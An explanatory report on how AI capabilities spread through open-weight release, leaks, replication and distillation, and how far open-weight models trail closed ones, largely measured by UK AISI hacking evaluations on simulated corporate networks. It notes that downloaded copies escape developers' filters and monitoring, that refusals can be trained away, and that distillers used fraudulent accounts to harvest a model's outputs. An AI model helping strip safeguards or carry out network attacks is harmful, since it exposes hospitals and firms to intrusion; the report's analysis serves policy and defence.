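# The spread of AI models and knowledge: risks from open release, weak safety practice and deployment without oversight

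## What spreads, and why it can be dangerous

AI models and knowledge spread when a capability that one organisation has built reaches others. The organisation may share it deliberately, by putting a finished model online or describing its methods in a paper. Others may also get it without the organisation's consent, when a model leaks, a thief copies it, or a competitor trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Safety researchers study this process because a capability can spread without the precautions around it. The developer, the organisation that trains a model, may test it for months and watch how customers use it. The deployer, whoever runs the model for some purpose, may be a different organisation with other habits and perhaps other intentions.

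### The parts of a model

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. During training, software runs the model on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes this procedure. The finished weights contain the model's abilities, which nobody writes in by hand.

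Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, copy it, study its internal workings and change it without asking the developer. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Anyone with the weights also avoids the largest expense, the initial training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to Bengio and colleagues.

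The training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. Researchers can use it to look for the source of an odd answer or to train a new model. The code includes inference code, which runs a finished model, and training code, which produces one. CSET, a Georgetown University centre for research on technology and security, points out that rebuilding a model from scratch typically requires nearly all of these components, plus an account of how the developer used them.

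Methods are the know-how for designing the network, selecting the data, and planning the content and order of the training stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large and varied body of material. In post-training, the developer shapes the model for use, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Knowing a method saves much of the trial and error of building a model, though it doesn't provide a working one. Methods also spread easily, because researchers publish papers and change jobs, and because one laboratory's use of an idea doesn't prevent others from using it.

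Computing power is the one part nobody can download. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes far less, but can still require expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even with its weights in a compact format. Those chips cost about $200,000, excluding the server. Some small models, however, run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether a given person can use it).

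### From internal use to full openness

Developers choose how much of this to release. Bengio and colleagues place the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The table condenses their scale slightly and adds gated download, which Meta tried in 2023.

| Release option | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; they have no contact with the model | Flamingo (Google) |
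| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests to the model from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model while the developer keeps the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Gated download | Apply for the weights, then run and change the model | LLaMA (Meta, February 2023) |
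| Public weights | Download, run and change the model without applying | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code | Also examine how the developer made the model | BLOOM (BigScience) |

In the first four rows, the developer keeps the weights and the model counts as closed. A model is open-weight once anyone can download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds. Gated download is between the two, because the developer chooses the recipients but each of them then has a complete copy. Models in the last row can still come with conditions. BLOOM's licence, for example, restricts some uses, which the strictest definition of full openness doesn't allow.

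A developer can also use a staged release, widening access step by step and checking for problems in between. It can open a closed model later, but it cannot recall the weights once others have downloaded them.

Many people call open-weight models "open source". The term comes from software, where it means that anyone can read and change the source code under a licence with few conditions; CSET refers to ten criteria that a licence and program must meet. Most downloadable models do not meet these criteria. Their developers publish the weights, which are the product of training, but keep the data and training code private. Meta's Llama models, for example, came with inference code but no training code, and under a restrictive licence. A programmer who has the weights is roughly in the position of someone who has a finished program without its source code, although fine-tuning makes a model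 much easier to alter than most finished programs. Even specialists use the term loosely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applies "open-source" to any model that is freely public, without precise requirements on the licence.

### Two kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. Some safeguards, called system-level safeguards, are outside the model's weights, in the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. If a user asks a chatbot for a poison gas recipe, a separate filter might recognise the request and block it before any answer appears. Other system-level safeguards include usage monitoring and account bans.

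A weight-level safeguard comes from training and goes wherever the weights go. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse to write an email that impersonates a bank. A developer can also leave a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model can give less help to someone who asks about it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking data from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

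A person who downloads a model gets only what is in the weights. The developer's filters, monitoring and account bans do not apply to the downloaded copy, and that person can try to train away the model's refusals.

### Malice and carelessness

The more familiar danger is that as AI spreads, people who mean harm gain access to its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well-documented uses of AI, but add that systematic data on how common and severe they are is still limited.

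Models also spread to people who mean no harm but take too little care. A firm might build a customer-service assistant on a downloaded model with a known flaw and never learn that a fix exists. The developer of a closed model can fix the flaw for all users at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and rely on users to switch. An ordinary user may neglect to do so, and an attacker who exploits the flaw has good reason not to. Seger and colleagues treat the persistence of such flaws as a separate risk from malicious use.

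A laboratory that means no harm can still be careless. It can use another laboratory's methods to train a powerful model but skip the tests that the other laboratory ran.

Distinguishing malice from carelessness is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Identity checks might keep a known fraudster away from a service, but they would not stop a respectable company from connecting an unsupervised model to its email. Clear warnings could help that company but would not deter the fraudster. A single case can also involve both, as when a developer with poor security lets its weights leak to criminals.

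### From published ideas to published weights

Early writing on the subject dealt more with ideas than with files. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how greater openness would affect the long-term course of AI. He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. Bostrom's working definition of openness covered source code, platforms, algorithms and scientific ideas, but did not mention model weights.

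Bostrom expected the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good, but he worried about the final stretch before extremely advanced AI. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close competitors. A leader that stops for six months to build in controls might then lose its place to "some other less careful developer", so carelessness can create danger even if no one intends harm.

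OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Fearing malicious use, OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, along with the dataset and training code. It named misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam among the possible abuses. It did release a much smaller version with 124 million weights (a figure it first gave as 117 million).

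OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a version of 355 million weights in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model, and the average scores, from smallest to largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI nevertheless reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it could not be aware of every threat.

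In February, OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce its GPT-2 results, and that holding back the full model would limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 independently, and other organisations had released larger models by the time the full version came out. The delay seems to have been reasonably successful in its modest aim. It allowed some months for study, but it could not have kept the capability at OpenAI alone.

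The next episode tested gated download. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered a family of language models, the largest with 65 billion weights, under a licence for noncommercial research. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, a file-sharing link to the model appeared on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noted that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its approach. After the code-hosting site GitHub received a copyright takedown request, one user's copy there went offline. Such requests can get a file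 removed from a website that hosts it, but they don't affect copies people have already made.

Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would still continue its open research practices. In June, members of the U.S. Senate (2023) wrote to ask the company how it had assessed the risk of the release, and listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment as possible results. Their letter records concern about potential misuse more than actual damage. A month later, Meta deliberately published the weights of the successor, Llama 2. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft of model weights as of December 2025.

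In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek publicly released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On a number of benchmarks, R1 performed about as well as o1, a leading closed reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek also used distillation to produce smaller versions of R1, and Solaiman and colleagues note that one with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer. DeepSeek v3, the large model that R1 is built on, needs chips worth about $256,000.

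Many more releases followed. Alibaba's Qwen models, also Chinese, gained a wide following, and in August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, compared the year to the Cambrian explosion and counted only four substantial providers of closed models.

By late 2026, some of the world's most powerful AI systems are free to download, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, although the best closed models are still some months ahead. Moonshot AI announced the current example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, claiming it rivals the top American models at coding, and put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "open-weight"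 and in the class of three trillion weights, about two thousand times as many as GPT-2 had.

Few people will run a model of that size at home. At one byte per weight, it takes up about 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 38 chips, which would cost about $950,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues used. A more compact format would lower the cost, and anyone who cannot buy the chips can rent them from a cloud provider.

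## How far open models trail the frontier

Anyone who can pay for the chips can run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and get abilities that only closed models had some months earlier. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, researchers test open and closed models on the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open one, and subtract the release dates. They normally count only models that a developer has released, at least to selected customers, because outsiders cannot test the rest.

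Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, for example, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Among closed models, GPT-5 had come close in August 2025, with 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. Measured from that date, Kimi K2.6 lagged closed models by five months.

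Small errors in the scores can change the estimated lag a lot. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the model may be equal to GPT-5, which would make the lag more than eight months. If its true score is four points higher than the one it received, it equals Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and the lag would be only two and a half months. An average over several models is therefore more reliable than an estimate from one.

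### The British tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skill. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

One part of the comparison has 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the human experience they usually require. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight call for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as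 well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the gap between the two at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The range called "The Last Ones" represents a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the frontier in hacking.

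GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven on a long one. A long attack takes planning and persistence as well as hacking knowledge, and AISI cannot tell which of these a model lacked when it stalled. AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

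The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use each developer's advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose charges may differ.

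DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 a run, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model fails at random, but not much if it gets stuck at the same step each time.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had judged in a separate report that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though well below the strongest closed American models. The joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still well below the leading models.

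The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs websites' code inside the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw for an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was widest for the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

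On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. These averages are only a rough guide to progress because, as TechInformed notes, the later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, succeeding in three of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

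Kimi K3 first completed the range about three months after a closed model first did. By then the best closed models were completing it in six or seven runs out of ten, making them much more reliable than Kimi K3. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so these numbers measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and found a similar split. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark at the end of 2025, and closed models first succeeded in early 2026. Kimi K3 had no confirmed success on FrontierCyber, where a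 model must look for unknown weaknesses in real software.

By December, AISI had built harder ranges and tested the next model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the three ranges:

- **Doing Life** is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On average they reached steps 20 and 19.
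- **Doing Life Advanced** starts the attacker outside the network with no passwords, facing one deliberately vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, though it reached step 21.
- **Zero Energy** has no planted route and no known way in. Both models failed in all 12 of their attempts.

Three successes against two supports AISI's description of the two models as comparable, but with so few attempts it is no evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or jailbreak it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, then at a success rate of three in ten, one completed attack on Doing Life costs about $140 including the failures.

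Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, or closer to five months measured to the release of its weights in November. The lag could be longer still, because under this method it should be measured from the earliest closed model that would have performed as well, which might be older than Mythos 5.

### Why the estimates differ

On tests of general ability, the lag is usually shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI put it at three months on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) raised that to four months for the period since January 2026. For hacking alone, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind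 on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
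| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Harder cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |

Estimates of the lag vary largely because they measure different skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks the gap on a general index from Artificial Analysis, puts DeepSeek V4-Pro 2.2 months behind. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the same model is five months behind. Open-weight models also trailed by longer, about seven months, on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's hacking scores might be weak because it was distilled from a closed model's answers on other subjects.

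The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 110 results. Open models lagged by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight whose questions are private. Developers can tune their models to a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data by accident. Closed models can benefit from this too, so the difference suggests that public tests inflate the scores of open-weight models more, but it doesn't prove why.

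An easy test can completely hide the gap between two models if both score close to the maximum. For example, in spring 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked about equally good at hacking on several benchmarks. Epoch AI explains that some of those benchmarks were almost solved, and that some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, deals with ageing tests by dividing the history of open models into eras and using each era's benchmarks.

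Timing explains some of the rest, because the lag shrinks when a strong open-weight model appears and grows again when closed developers move ahead. Epoch AI published its figure for hacking in mid-October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

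The gap can also be expressed as the length of task that models can complete. METR, a research organisation, measures task length by how long the task takes a human, and a model's "50% horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, finds that this horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. That lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model's horizon is about 1.74 times (2 to the power of 0.8) as long as the best open-weight model's. When the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the best open-weight model's horizon is therefore about seven hours.

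Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. Mozilla finds that the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months. If open-weight and frontier models both kept improving at their current rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. The Artificial Analysis scores also suggest that the lag has shrunk, from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. But Epoch AI's general figure for the lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The evidence for a lasting trend is weak, but there is much stronger evidence that the lag is less than a year, since all the estimates since 2025 fall below that.

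### From the data centre to the home computer

Models that run on a home computer take longer to catch up than larger models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. That finding predates the large jump in models' hacking ability in spring 2026, so it is uncertain whether small models will acquire those skills as quickly.

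The longer wait for models that run on home hardware may not matter to a criminal with some money, because renting a large model by the token is cheap. The main advantage of home hardware is privacy, since no hosting company can see what the user does.

### What the lag leaves out

A model may perform better in use than it did under test conditions. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for instance with better instructions or tools. AISI did no special elicitation in its July tests and thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune a model for hacking. Both points suggest that the true lag is somewhat shorter than the measured one.

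Unreleased models have the opposite effect. Closed developers use new models internally before releasing them to customers, and outside testers can rarely include them in comparisons. Epoch AI's data on model scores lists a Google DeepMind system called AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Including such systems would move the frontier forward and lengthen the lag.

The ranges also lack human defenders, who in a real network might notice an intruder and cut off access, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. This helps both open and closed models, so it may not change the lag much, but it does limit what success on a range shows about real attacks. AISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has initial access. Breaking into a better-defended network, such as a bank's, would require far more capability.

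The most important thing the gap leaves out is how capable open models are. AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months in July and about the same in December, but open models got better at hacking over roughly the same period. In June, the best open-weight model at hacking typically stalled about a third of the way through "The Last Ones". By November, anyone could download one that sometimes completed an attack on a better-protected network. Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. This lag hurts a company that wants to sell an open model as the best available, but it does little to protect a hospital with old software, whose safety depends on what attackers can do rather than how their model ranks.

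### Time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of weakness, its developer can offer access to software makers and security teams first, while monitoring other users. The defenders can then find and fix flaws in their own systems, ideally before an open-weight model with the same ability is released and attackers can use it without supervision.

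Four to seven months gives defenders little time to fix flaws before open models catch up. Suppose a software maker takes two months to find and fix a flaw with the new closed model, and a hospital takes another four to test and install the fix. The hospital is then protected after six months, but attackers could already have an open model that can find the flaw. Defenders also need access to the closed model, and not all of them have it. In June 2026, Martin reports, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, so some defenders abroad could not use it to find flaws before open models caught up.

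Other closed models can also shorten defenders' head start. Axios reported in May that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected, because GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two runs out of ten, only one fewer than Mythos Preview. The report somewhat overstated the case, since Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits. A closed rival also poses less risk than an open one, because its developer can still monitor users and block accounts.

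Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more once the open-weight model arrives. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Delangue's argument seems right for large online services, which can update all their systems at once. Papadatos's argument is stronger for organisations that depend on old equipment and a few overworked technicians.

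Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 at some point in 2027. Those closed models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, although a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. The centre advises organisations to invest in basic protections now and to use AI for defence.

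## How others catch up without being given the weights

Closed developers do not release their weights, yet open-weight models trail theirs by a few months. An organisation that wants to catch up can copy published methods, wait for training to become cheaper, or train on a stronger model's answers. Occasionally someone gets the weights through a leak or theft.

### Replication from published methods

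To replicate a model, a laboratory starts from whatever the original developer has disclosed, which may be a full paper with code or little more than a demonstration that something works. It then uses its own data, chips and engineers to train a new model from scratch. The new model has similar abilities but different weights, and its only safeguards are those the laboratory builds.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is an example of how long catching up once took. Ben Cottier traced GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. An explicit replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months, in May 2022.

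Before OPT-175B, developers mostly arrived at models like GPT-3 by making small changes to existing methods, and none of them released the result, according to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022). The main obstacle was a lack of computing power. Replication became cheaper over time. The final training run cost an estimated $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. With trial and error included, the estimates are $49 million and $6 million, so the copy cost about an eighth as much. Cottier's *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (2022) attributes the drop to better chips for the money, published information and free software. Even so, only well-funded companies and large collaborations built such models.

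Reasoning models spread faster. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Part of the reason may be that once one laboratory has shown something is possible, others put real effort into it, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect.

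Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek extracted o1's hidden reasoning. If that is true, R1 relied partly on distillation. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, is a better example of replication. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

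A follower that knows the leader's method is still at a disadvantage. If its training run takes three months, the leader has those three months to improve. Followers also have to find out which details matter. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they still need trial and error even though they can read other developers' papers. Leaders also read their rivals' papers. For these reasons Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

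### Cheaper training

Even a laboratory that learns nothing about a particular model can match it later for less money, because chips and algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a short formula:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training. The function fₕ turns that money into a number of calculations, depending on the price of chips. The function fₐ turns the calculations into performance, p, depending on how good the algorithms are. As chips and algorithms improve, a developer can get more performance for the same money or reach the same performance for less.

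The falling cost of a given performance is the access effect, which lets more organisations reach a level that once only the richest could afford. The rising performance for a given sum is the performance effect, which benefits everyone who trains models, including the leader. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run and efficiency then triples every year:

| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | What a new $100 million run would have cost at the start |
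|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |

After two years, a company with $11 million can train a model as good as the original, which cost $100 million. But a leader that still spends $100 million stays ahead, because that now buys a model that would have cost $900 million at the start.

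A tripling each year is close to the rates that Pilz and colleagues report. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition, a factor of 2.5 a year. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. Together, these cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

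Those figures are old and come from image recognition, so they are a weak guide to the cost of training a language model in 2026. If efficiency only doubled each year, matching the $100 million model after two years would cost $25 million, and if it rose fivefold each year, it would cost $4 million.

The formula also assumes that everyone spends a constant amount and benefits equally from each improvement. In practice, leaders have widened their advantage by raising their spending much faster than others and becoming more secretive about their algorithms. AI companies' investment grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest ones. Some leaders also design their own chips. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Because of this secrecy, efficiency gains reach other laboratories later, often when an employee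 changes jobs.

When performance nears a ceiling, the leader gains almost nothing from further improvement and everyone else can catch up. Software for reading handwritten digits, for example, has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually discover a dangerous capability first and that others will acquire it later. In the meantime, the largest investors' better models may help with defence, as they can with software flaws. This defence may fail in biology, because even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Some biological models were also cheap to train from the start. AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing power that GPT-3 needed, so an organisation that wants a similar model may not have to wait for prices to fall.

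### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions or tasks to a stronger model (the teacher), throws out the poor answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce the rest. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

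In the original technical sense of distillation, the student model also learns the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, so Interconnects prefers to call today's practice "training on synthetic data". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, according to Epoch AI. But very small student models lose much of the original's ability. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The saving in computing power varies by subject. On one mathematics benchmark, ordinary training would have taken at least a hundred times as much computing power as distillation, but on a set of hard science questions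 only several times as much. For broad ability, Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving, probably less than tenfold.

Reinforcement learning is one reason for the limit. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and whatever led to success is strengthened. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a distiller can't copy them from a teacher, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Drawing on experience at Zyphra, which itself distils, Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the copied data mostly gives a model its start and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

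Distillers are also limited to the outputs they can get from the teacher model. Developers can reserve their best models for selected customers or internal use, and filters block some subjects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking, so anyone who collects Claude's output will find few of them.

### The dispute of 2026

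In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

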